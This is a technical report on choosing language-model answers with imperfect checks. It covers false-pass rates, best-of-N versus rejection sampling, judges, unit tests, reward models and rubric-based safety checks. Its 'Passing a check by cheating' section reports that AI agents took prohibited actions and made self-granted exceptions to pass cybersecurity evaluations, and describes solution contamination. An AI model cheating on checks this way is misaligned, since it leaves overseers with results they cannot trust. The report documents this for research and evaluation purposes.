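At p = 0.01, with a thousand draws, the selected answer would be correct close to 100% of the time using the exact check, but only 15% of the time using the flawed one. The false passes also make accuracy level off after fewer draws. With the flawed check, accuracy gets halfway to its ceiling in 12 draws, while the exact check needs 69 draws to reach 50%.

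With few draws, false passes lower the success rate only slightly, so a small trial can make a flawed check look almost exact. Iyengar proves that false passes lower the rate by at most N × f × (1 − p), compared with a check that has the same t and never passes a bad answer. At p = 0.1 and two draws, the rate falls from 17.2% to 16.8%.

### The odds factor

The effect of the check is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a good answer divided by the probability of a bad one. Before the check, the odds are p/(1 − p). Among passing candidates they are

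tp / (f(1 − p)) = (t/f) × p/(1 − p).

The check multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 18 in the example. At p = 0.5, even odds become 18 to 1, or 95%. At p = 0.2, odds of 1 to 4 become 4.5 to 1, or 82%. At p = 0.01, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or only 15%. In a typical safety case with p = 0.99, odds of 99 to 1 become 1,782 to 1, and the share of unsafe answers falls from 1% to about 0.06%.

Each new candidate starts from the generator's original odds and goes through the check once, so this factor applies only once to each answer, however many are drawn. On a given prompt, an answer that passes on the hundredth draw is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first.

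The formula also gives the accuracy a check needs to reach a target. Reaching 95% at p = 0.01 requires raising the odds from 1:99 to 19:1, a factor of 1,881. With t = 0.9, the false pass rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%. Improving t hardly helps, since even t = 1 would only raise the factor from 18 to 20 with f at 5%. A low t mainly increases the number of draws needed. If a stricter check halved both t and f, the ceiling would not change, but rejection sampling would take twice as many draws.

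Selecting with a check is no better than picking at random when t = f, and worse when t is below f. Either can happen on a single prompt even when the check is good on average. If the generator keeps making the same mistake and the check misses it, f for that prompt can be close to 1.

### Checking the same answer again

A second check on the same candidate can apply another factor if its errors are independent of the first check's. If a candidate has to pass two such checks, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, they act as one check with t = 0.81 and f = 0.0025. The factor is then 18 × 18 = 324, and the ceiling at p = 0.1 rises from 67% to 97%.

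Repeated calls to a language model judge are usually not independent, because an answer that fools the judge once tends to fool it again. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability of passing a single call. The system makes an odd number of calls, k, and goes with the majority. Let t_k and f_k be the resulting true and false pass rates. The odds factor is now t_k/f_k, so k calls lower the ceiling below that of a single call exactly when

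f_k/f_1 > t_k/t_1.

Majority checking lowers the ceiling when it increases false passes by a larger factor than true passes. The table compares three judges that all have t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 on a single call.

| How the judge errs | Ceiling at p = 0.1, one call | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently: every good answer passes 90% of calls, every bad one 5% | 67% | 94% | 100% |
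| Always the same way: 1 bad answer in 20 passes every call, 1 good answer in 10 fails every call | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Partly the same way: 1 bad answer in 15 passes 75% of calls and the rest never do, 1 good answer in 10 fails every call | 67% | 64% | 60% |

In the last row, each deceptive answer fails a quarter of single calls, but the majority vote gradually removes that chance of catching it, so the false pass rate rises from 5% to 6.7%. Voting can't raise the true pass rate, which stays at 90%.

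The ceiling can rise even when the false pass rate rises. In Iyengar's example with p = 0.4, a majority vote over unlimited calls raises the false pass rate from 47% to 60%. But every good answer passes 60% of single calls, so the majority vote eventually passes all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. In his data on real judges, majority checking raises the ceiling on most questions in one benchmark and lowers it on most in another.

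Other ways of combining calls also raise the ceiling whenever they raise the ratio of true to false passes. For the partly consistent judge in the table, requiring all three calls to pass cuts the false pass rate to 2.8% and raises the ceiling to 78%. This requirement rejects no additional good answers because the judge gives each good answer the same verdict on every call. If a judge also wavered on good answers, the requirement would reject more of them and more draws would be needed.

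### Scores with a threshold

Raising the threshold on a graded score lowers both t and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t on the vertical axis against f on the horizontal axis for every threshold. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing passes, to the top-right corner, where it is so low that everything passes. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is the diagonal between these corners. The area under the curve is the probability that a random good candidate outscores a random bad one.

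Dorner and colleagues prove that on a single prompt, p and the ROC curve completely determine how accurate both rejection sampling and best-of-N are. For rejection sampling, a threshold picks one point (f, t) on the curve. The accuracy is tp/s and the average number of draws is 1/s. The ratio t/f is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. As the threshold rises, the point moves toward the origin, and the slope of the line approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, m. The accuracy therefore approaches

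mp / (mp + 1 − p).

If some good answers score higher than every bad one, the curve starts partway up the vertical axis and the limit is 100%.

Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, because each candidate has to beat the others. Take a candidate that is bad, and let F be the share of bad answers that would outscore it, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Write T(F) for the true pass rate at the threshold with false pass rate F. Another candidate then scores below this one with probability

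ψ(F) = 1 − pT(F) − (1 − p)F.

The bad candidate wins if all N − 1 others score below it, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be that winner, so

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. With two draws, the formula simplifies to a gain over a single draw of p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the curve. With many draws, only the part of the curve near the origin matters, and Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-N approaches the same limit as rejection sampling.

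A pure pass/fail check is the special case with one corner. Breaking ties at random amounts to joining the known points with straight lines, so the curve runs from the origin to (f, t) and from there to the top right. Its slope at the origin is t/f, which makes the limit equal to the precision ceiling. If c is that ceiling, the best-of-N formula reduces to

accuracy = c − (c − p)(1 − s)^(N−1).

This version returns a failed candidate when none pass, so its accuracy with one draw is p. Each further draw closes a fraction s of the remaining gap to the ceiling, and s is 13.5% when p = 0.1.

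### Equal compute

At p = 0.1, rejection sampling with the example check takes 7.4 draws on average and is right 67% of the time. Best-of-8 uses slightly more draws and is right 46% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of draws whenever the ROC curve is concave and some threshold gives that average. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, so a higher score never means lower odds that the answer is correct. The curve for a pass/fail check is concave if t is at least f.

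The proof compares a fixed threshold with a varying one. Rejection sampling that takes N draws on average uses a fixed threshold that passes exactly 1/N of the candidates, and it is wrong with probability N(1 − p) times its false pass rate. The best-of-N error has the same form, except that the false pass rate is averaged over thresholds whose acceptance rates vary around 1/N. On a concave curve, loosening a threshold adds more false passes than tightening it by the same amount removes, so this variation can only raise the average.

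Rejection sampling's advantage over best-of-N shrinks as compute grows. Dorner and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of math problems, using the small open model Qwen3-1.7B to generate answers. They found that rejection sampling did better at low compute and that best-of-N matched it at higher compute.

### Why small trials do not predict large ones

For a single prompt with a concave curve, best-of-N never gets less accurate as N grows. Accuracy can therefore fall only if the curve is not concave, for example because some bad answers get the highest scores.

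Suppose p = 0.5 and a graded score passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, as before, but 1% of bad answers are so persuasive that they outscore everything else. Best-of-N is right 50% of the time with one draw, 91% with eight and 58% with a hundred. With a thousand it is right less than 1% of the time, because the candidates almost always include a persuasive wrong answer. If the designer reduces the same score to pass or fail, the persuasive answers tie with the other passing ones, and accuracy rises to 95% and stays there.

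Small trials can miss such a group. If only one bad answer in 100,000 were that persuasive, these answers would lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points at any N up to 100, but accuracy would still eventually fall to zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that whenever a score's accuracy levels off below 100%, there are other scores whose accuracy matches it as closely as desired up to any chosen N and then goes to zero or to 100%. If the accuracy curve is known to be concave, it cannot fall to zero, but it could still approach 100%.

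Low-compute results depend on the whole curve or on its top-right end, while the limit depends on the bottom-left corner. Dorner and colleagues tested best-of-N on one grade-school math question, using different small open models as checks. Accuracy was nearly the same with each model for up to three draws, then diverged.

A check known to be pure pass/fail is an exception in principle, because its best-of-N formula has only three unknowns, c, p and s. Exact accuracies at one, two and three draws would therefore determine the ceiling. Real measurements are noisy, so labeling a sample of candidates and estimating t and f directly is usually more practical.

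### More draws across many prompts

A system that abstains when no sample passes the check can return a growing share of wrong answers as the number of samples N increases, even though its accuracy never falls on any single prompt. This happens because hard prompts need more samples than easy ones before an answer passes.

Take a set of prompts in which half have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with the same check for all of them. Averaging the success formula over the two groups gives:

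| Maximum draws | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Wrong answers among those returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 4% | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 42% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 10 | 51% | 22% | 27% | 30% |
| 100 | 55% | 45% | 0.1% | 45% |

The share of right answers keeps rising with more draws, as it must if no prompt gets worse. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds only 4 percentage points of right answers but 23 points of wrong ones. Almost all the added wrong answers come from hard prompts on which the system would otherwise have abstained.

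The number of draws before the first pass therefore helps predict whether the selected answer is wrong. An answer that passes on the first draw is wrong 14% of the time. When the first nine candidates fail and the tenth passes, the prompt is 96% likely to be hard, and the answer is wrong 81% of the time. If someone already knew whether the prompt was hard, the number of failed draws would not improve the prediction.

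In safety, hostile prompts can be the hard ones. Suppose the generator produces safe answers only 20% of the time on the 1% of prompts that are hostile, and 99% of the time on the rest. A system that draws one answer and refuses if that answer fails the check returns unsafe answers to 4% of hostile prompts. If it keeps drawing until an answer passes, that rises to 18%. On ordinary prompts, the rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.056%. Across all prompts, it rises from about 0.09% to 0.24%, and hostile prompts then account for about three-quarters of the unsafe answers.

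### When best-of-N is the best possible method

The ROC results describe a particular score. Some theoretical work assumes only that the score's average error is known, and compares best-of-N with the best guarantee any selection method could offer under that assumption.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the check's error as ε², the mean squared difference between its score and the true reward on the generator's own answers. They define regret as how far the selected answer's average true reward falls below that of an answer drawn from a better target distribution. Let C be the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the generator, averaged over the target's answers. No method can guarantee a regret below √(C × ε²), up to a constant factor.

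For rewards in general, best-of-N falls short of that guarantee. Even with the best choice of N, its regret can be of order ε^(2/3), which is larger than ε when the error is small. If N is too large, the regret can grow like √(N × ε²), because more draws include more of the rare answers whose scores are far too high. Huang and colleagues construct examples of both. However, best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee if the largest ratio for any answer is no greater than the average ratio.

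Binary rewards satisfy this condition. When an answer is either right or wrong, the natural target is the rejection-sampling distribution for an exact check. The average and largest ratios are then both 1/p, and the required N is of order (1/p) × log(1/ε). With rewards on a continuous scale, a target can make a few excellent answers much more likely while the average ratio stays small, and best-of-N then needs far more draws to find them. Huang and colleagues expect the same difficulty if a grader judges whether a proof is correct as well as checking its final answer.

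Even an optimal guarantee can be weak. For a pass/fail check, ε² is the probability that the check is wrong, p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f. In the running example at p = 0.1, ε² is 0.055, so √(ε²/p) is 0.74 before any constants. The actual shortfall at the ceiling is only 0.33. The guarantee is looser because it also has to cover scores whose errors are concentrated at the very top.

Those errors occur with binary rewards. Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per grade-school math problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small and now old open model. Best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single draw with a weak reward model, OASST, and 13% more accurate with a stronger one, ARMO-RM. The drop with OASST means that its ROC curve cannot have been concave on every problem.

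One proposed method is more cautious. It weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a cutoff and ignores answers below the cutoff. A parameter β sets how cautious it is. The method reaches the best possible guarantee for general rewards and keeps it as N grows. On a pass/fail check scored 1 and 0, it has exactly the same target distribution as rejection sampling whenever β is no larger than the acceptance rate s.

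Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success differently. They use the win rate, which is the probability that the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the generator, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the score's error by how often it is wrong about which of two draws from the generator is better. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, even when rewards are not binary.

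For right-or-wrong answers, the win rate is (1 + accuracy − p)/2. Win rate and accuracy therefore rank methods identically, and a drop in accuracy lowers the win rate by half as much. This is why both analyses favor tuned best-of-N in the binary case, although they disagree about rewards in general.

In Sriraman and Block's analysis, N still has to be tuned, because best-of-N again favors overrated answers when N is too large. Their remedy is to draw N candidates and return a random one from the top N/M, rounded up, where M is a fixed number. They prove that this rule has the same kind of guarantee as tuned best-of-N, and that the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. In the example with persuasive wrong answers, choosing at random from the top 40% would be right about 94.5% of the time with many draws, while the accuracy of best-of-N would fall toward zero. Rejection sampling on a pass/fail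 check does much the same, because it chooses at random from the top share s of the generator's answers. Both methods still require someone to choose the size of the top share.

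## Evidence from math answers, proofs and unit tests

Real checks differ widely in how much wrong work they pass. Proof checkers pass almost none, answer keys and test suites pass more, and language model judges can pass half of all wrong answers. Reward models have no pass rate until someone sets a threshold. This order is rough because checks of the same kind can differ a lot.

### Proof checkers

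Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that use a check on language model outputs. Eight relied on a check that never passes wrong work, which was a proof checker in every case.

The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. Suppose a user asks for a proof that a − b is at least 0 for all natural numbers a and b, which is false because 2 − 3 is −1. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 when the true result is negative, so a careless translation turns the claim into a true statement with a short, valid proof. Every candidate for that prompt proves the same faulty statement, so sampling more candidates cannot help.

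Somebody therefore has to check the translation against the original problem, and that check can also be wrong. It is manageable for a competition problem a few lines long. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that translating proofs from research mathematics into formal language still takes a lot of work. People or language models therefore still have to check many proofs by reading them in ordinary prose.

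### Answer keys and voting

Coverage on a multiple-choice test can be high even if the model does no reasoning. With four options per question, a random guess matches the answer key 25% of the time, and at least one of ten random guesses matches it 94% of the time.

A deployed system usually has no answer key, so many systems use agreement among the candidates instead. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. Iyengar reports that voting accuracy stays near 43% on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, older open model, while coverage reaches 98%. With many draws, voting returns whichever answer the generator produces most often. It finds a right answer that appears in 20% of draws if no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, but misses one that appears in 40% if a single wrong answer appears in 45%. The 43% is therefore roughly the share of problems on which the right answer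 is the most common one.

Voting on the text of answers loses some accuracy because equal answers can be written differently. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) drew five candidates for each of 250 hard MATH problems from the open model Qwen3.6-35B in each of three separate runs. Choosing from the largest group of mathematically equal answers was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than voting on the text. Asking a language model to pick a candidate was 2 to 3 points less accurate than voting.

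On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, selection could do little to improve accuracy because the same model gave the same letter in all five candidates 88% of the time. A perfect selector would have raised accuracy only from 47.6% to 50.7%. A language model selector corrected 5 wrong first answers but replaced 15 right ones, so accuracy fell to 46.0%.

### What unit tests miss

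HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python tasks with unit tests, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests for the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from older models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. They counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

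One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small and old open model, wrote a program that also cut off everything after each number's decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other false passes mishandled empty lists or ran too slowly on large inputs. Some tasks had much weaker tests than others. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were right. The false passes also tended to be less readable, for instance by ignoring a naming style the prompt had requested.

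Passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Because of the precision ceiling, several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they produced.

### Charging for false passes

A wrong program and a missing one count the same toward accuracy, although a hidden bug can do more damage than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which a correct program earned 1 point and a false pass subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. If none of the first K attempts passed, the score was 0. They used 200 programs per HumanEval task and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings.

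With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts (K) was at most five for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though the attempts added no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty, the best K was zero.

The mix of easy and hard tasks explains the low numbers. Stroebl and colleagues approximate Llama 3.1 8B by assuming that 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those figures imply the following results for a system that stops at the first pass:

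| Attempt | First pass comes here and is right | First pass comes here and is wrong | Share of these passes that are wrong | Attempt is worthwhile if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% | 0.62 |

After one attempt, 83% of the tasks still unsolved are hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be wrong than right. If the penalty for a false pass is 1, the system should stop after two attempts, and if it is 2, after one. If the penalty is below about 0.6, every further attempt helps on average, so no finite number of attempts is best.

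The measured share of false passes rose sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. When the penalty was small, the Code Llama and Command models could therefore make many more attempts before the score fell. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

### Why a stronger model's errors pass more often

Iyengar used the same kind of data and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by false pass rate almost matched the ranking by accuracy.

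The two findings are compatible because they use different denominators. Iyengar divides the number of false passes by the number of wrong programs, which gives f. Stroebl and colleagues divide the same number by the number of passing programs. The table combines Iyengar's two false pass rates with made-up accuracies of 10% and 85%, and assumes that the tests pass every correct program.

| Out of 1,000 programs | Weaker model | Stronger model |
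|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| False pass rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | about 14 | about 47 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

The stronger model's wrong programs pass far more often, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 67 for the weaker model and by only about 3 for the stronger one. The stronger model's odds start 51 times as high, which more than makes up the difference. Its f is higher plausibly because its mistakes are subtler and show up only on unusual inputs.

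A false pass rate measured with one generator can therefore be badly wrong for its successor. With a graded score, a designer can correct for this by moving the threshold. Iyengar compared two older open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 16 of 19 reward models, the wrong answers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed a fixed threshold more often than those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. A fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the designer has to add better tests.

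### Tests written by a language model

New code seldom comes with human-written tests, so a deployed system may have to generate its own. Hu compared human-written and generated tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Qwen3.6-35B wrote five candidate solutions per problem, and each method chose among the same five. The public tests are the examples that come with each problem. The counts cover 2,888 such sets of candidates.

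| Selection method | Accuracy | Wrong first candidates corrected | Right first candidates lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first candidate | 72.3% | – | – |
| Judge from a different model family | 74.3% | 175 | 118 |
| Generated tests | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| Judge from the same model family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
| Perfect choice | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

The public tests agreed with the official result on 93% of candidates, compared with 53% for the generated tests. At least one candidate passed the generated tests in only 36% of cases. In the rest, the tests had no effect because the system returned the first candidate, which is part of the reason the generated tests lost so few right answers. The public tests may overlap with the official ones, so Hu treats the public-test result as an upper bound on what a deployed system could achieve.

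Generated tests can also repeat the mistake in the programs they check. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added one misleading sentence to each programming task, for example that the input lists are sorted, but kept the required behavior and the hidden tests the same. A model wrote 64 programs from the misleading description, and a verifier wrote tests from the same description to choose among them. The generators were GPT-4o-mini and four small or mid-sized open models, all now old.

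On HumanEval+, the program selected from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's 64 candidates was correct on 86% of tasks with the original description and 72% with the misleading one. At least one candidate was correct on 91% and 84% of tasks, respectively. Selection therefore missed an available correct program on 5% of tasks with the original description and 12% with the misleading one. Such misses were more common with misleading descriptions in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

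In one task, the selected program treated every number after the first even number in a list as even. None of the generated tests contained a list that broke this pattern, so the program passed. The other 63 candidates included a correct program that checked every number.

He and colleagues found direct evidence that the tests contributed to the problem. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, adding the false sentence reduced the share of generated tests that contradicted it by 19 percentage points, while adding a true but irrelevant sentence had little effect. Removing the false sentence from only the test writer's prompt, with the candidates unchanged, reduced the number of correct programs missed for all three models tested.

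More evidence of the same kind barely helped. With the misleading description, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's selected program was right on 77.0% of HumanEval+ tasks. Generating more tests raised this to 78.0%, while sampling more candidates lowered it to 76.7%. A separate review of each program's robustness, which did not rely on the false sentence, raised it to 81.8%, or 82.4% with more computation. The gain is only seven or eight tasks out of about 150, so its size is uncertain. An improvement is consistent with the earlier result that a second check raises the ceiling most when its errors are independent of the first check's.

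Another option when the tests are weak is to improve the generator itself, which goes beyond selection because it changes the model. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on practice problems that the model wrote for each target problem. On difficult LiveCodeBench problems, this training outperformed rejection sampling with every set of tests tried, and its advantage over the best alternative grew as the tests became weaker. The training did not help when the model almost never produced a right answer to begin with.

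### Language model judges

Iyengar also analyzed public data in which eight language models judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge passed 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.8, averaged over all problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers each passed at least six of the eight judges.

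Replacing one judge call with the majority vote of nine barely changed these rates. The judges passed 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, and the accuracy of the selected answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, the same nine calls cut the pass rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right answers by 7%. The accuracy of the selected answer rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. The vote helps on GPQA because most judges there reject more of the wrong answers.

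The GPQA gain is measured with equal numbers of candidates and doesn't count the extra judge calls. If a judge call uses as much of the budget as drawing another candidate, always making nine calls does 3.8 points worse on average than the best use of the same budget, and always making one call does 2.6 points worse.

Dorner and colleagues had judges reason about each answer and then rate its correctness from 0 to 10, instead of giving a verdict. They usually repeated this five times and used the average as the score. All the models were open, and most were small. They collected 1,000 scored answers for each of several questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They estimated the judge's ROC curve from those answers and used it to predict the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N.

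The predictions were close, with errors below one percentage point on one question where Llama-3.2-3B generated the answers. However, Dorner and colleagues used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curves and simulate the selection, so the result supports the formulas but does not show how well a small sample would predict new answers.

Their comparison of the two methods on whole test sets covered GSM8K and MATH500, with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as judges. They capped rejection sampling at 25 draws and counted a prompt as wrong if no draw passed. On GSM8K, as on the single question described earlier, accuracy was the same with either judge when there were few draws, and the accuracies diverged as the number of draws grew.

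The judges also gave full marks freely. In the single-question experiments, rejection sampling often stopped after a few draws even when only a perfect score counted as a pass. The threshold cannot go above a perfect score, so a wrong answer with full marks passes at every setting. At the top of its range, the 51-value score therefore works like a pass/fail check.

### Checks that limit one kind of error

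Sometimes the check only decides what an expert reads next. A false pass then wastes some of the expert's time, but a false rejection may lose a rare valid proof for good. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the share of valid proofs that the check may reject, for example at 5%, and then reject as many invalid proofs as possible. They call this one-sided verification. With a 5% cap, it keeps t at 95% or higher and minimizes f.

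The OSVerify method separates finding possible errors from confirming them. It first divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. It then examines each possible error 16 times, with the whole proof in view, and records how often the model judges it serious enough to invalidate the proof. The highest of these rates is the proof's rejection score. Confirming a specific error seems easier than judging a whole proof. With the open model gpt-oss-120b on research-level problems, the area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for specific errors and 0.68 for whole proofs.

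The table gives the false pass rate on three sets of proofs when the check may reject at most 5% of valid ones. Every column uses gpt-oss-120b.

| Proofs | Vote of 16 judgments | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training for the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify, competition level | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research level | 64% | 42% | 38% |

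Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs they used to measure the result, so the rates could be worse on new problems. They also found that the benefit of adding votes leveled off. Iyengar found the same on MATH-500.

Research-level proofs remain difficult to filter. If one candidate in 100 is valid, then at the rates in the last row, an expert using voting as a filter would still read about 68 proofs for each valid one. With the trained version of OSVerify, the expert would read about 40.

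Nie and colleagues used stronger models to check research papers. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes, which experts confirmed, in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. The main conclusions of all 11 held after corrections. Whether such a paper should pass depends on whether the check covers only the conclusion or every step of the argument. OSVerify also served as the check in a system that proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a framework that connects several areas of number theory. The system used no proof checker, and experts confirmed the proofs afterward.

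A system that returns answers without expert review would instead cap the false pass rate, even if the check then rejects more good candidates, because further draws can replace them.

### Reward models

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how best-of-N declines at large N. They generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small, older open model, and scored them with OASST, the weak reward model mentioned earlier. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. They attribute the inflated scores to the reward model being less reliable on unusual answers.

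Their remedy subtracts a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so a large prediction error marks an answer as unusual. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
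| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty alone chooses the most typical answer without using the reward score. It did better than the reward model on all three benchmarks and better than the combination on two.

Other scores do much better on some tasks. Iyengar tested a score called Weaver, which combines several judges and reward models. The answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86 to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the pass/fail judges. But on GPQA, Weaver reached only about 43%, while a single judge call reached 46 to 49%. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a score will work on another, and a designer needs labeled answers from the intended task to choose a score.

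### Passing a check by cheating

All of these measurements concern honest mistakes. An agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, may also be able to get around the check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such behavior in its evaluations. It defines cheating as any action that is outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules. It did not prompt any model to cheat, and it used a language model to read each agent's full record of reasoning and actions. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

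Every frontier model that AISI tested tried to cheat on the cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions but still took them. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed records of past agent evaluations and found cases of what it calls solution contamination, where an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in a realistic setting. One example comes from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. Human reviewers confirmed each successful case that NIST reports. A fix obtained this way can pass every test and even be correct, so tests of the finished program cannot detect the contamination.

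Cheating matters most when honest success is rare. Suppose an agent passes by cheating in 1% of its attempts. If it also succeeds honestly in 50% of attempts, about 2% of its passes are cheats, but that share rises to about 91% if it succeeds honestly only once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who keeps retrying a very hard task until something passes will therefore usually end up with a cheat, and should have a person or a monitor read the record of actions before accepting the result.

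## Safety rules written as pass/fail checks

Running a program shows whether it works, but no comparable test shows whether an answer respects a safety policy. Developers therefore split the policy into statements that are true or false of an answer, have a language model judge each one, and combine the verdicts with a formula. Many papers call the list of statements a rubric or a checklist. A safety classifier, by contrast, learns from examples that people have labeled as harmful.

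### From a policy to yes/no statements

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI split a safety policy into narrow statements that a language model can check. The policy sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those that need a gentler refusal, such as messages about self-harm. Each type has its own list of statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticizes the user". OpenAI split the policy because language models judged narrow questions like these more accurately than they rated an answer against the whole policy. Even so, average accuracy on the statements depended heavily on the judge's size, rising from 44% with the smallest judge to 94% with the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4.

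DeepMind had already found that specific rules helped when it built Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 of them. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that human raters agreed more about violations of specific rules (0.53) than about harm in general (0.37), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A classifier that received the text of each rule also did better, detecting violations with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, while one trained on a single safe/unsafe label reached 0.77 with the same conversations.

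The drawback of specific rules is that they don't cover every harm. When raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the rules mentioned. A check built only from those rules would pass the harmful answers in those conversations even if the judge applied every rule correctly.

### One request, four answers

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbor's house unnoticed, and the policy calls for a short, polite refusal. The generator produces four candidates:

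- A apologizes and says it cannot help.
- B says it cannot help and calls the request disgusting.
- C apologizes, says it cannot help, and then explains how to force a window.
- D changes the subject to pizza.

The policy's author has written five statements, worded so that "yes" is always the good verdict.

| Statement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | yes | no | yes | no |
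| Says that it cannot help | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Does not insult or lecture the user | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Follows logically from the request | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gives no help with breaking in | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Number of yes verdicts | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Any reasonable formula picks A. If the generator had produced only B, C and D, the choice of formula would matter:

- Counting the yes verdicts picks C, the only harmful answer.
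- Requiring all five verdicts to be yes rejects all three. Best-of-N then returns one at random, so it returns C a third of the time unless the designer has added a fallback.
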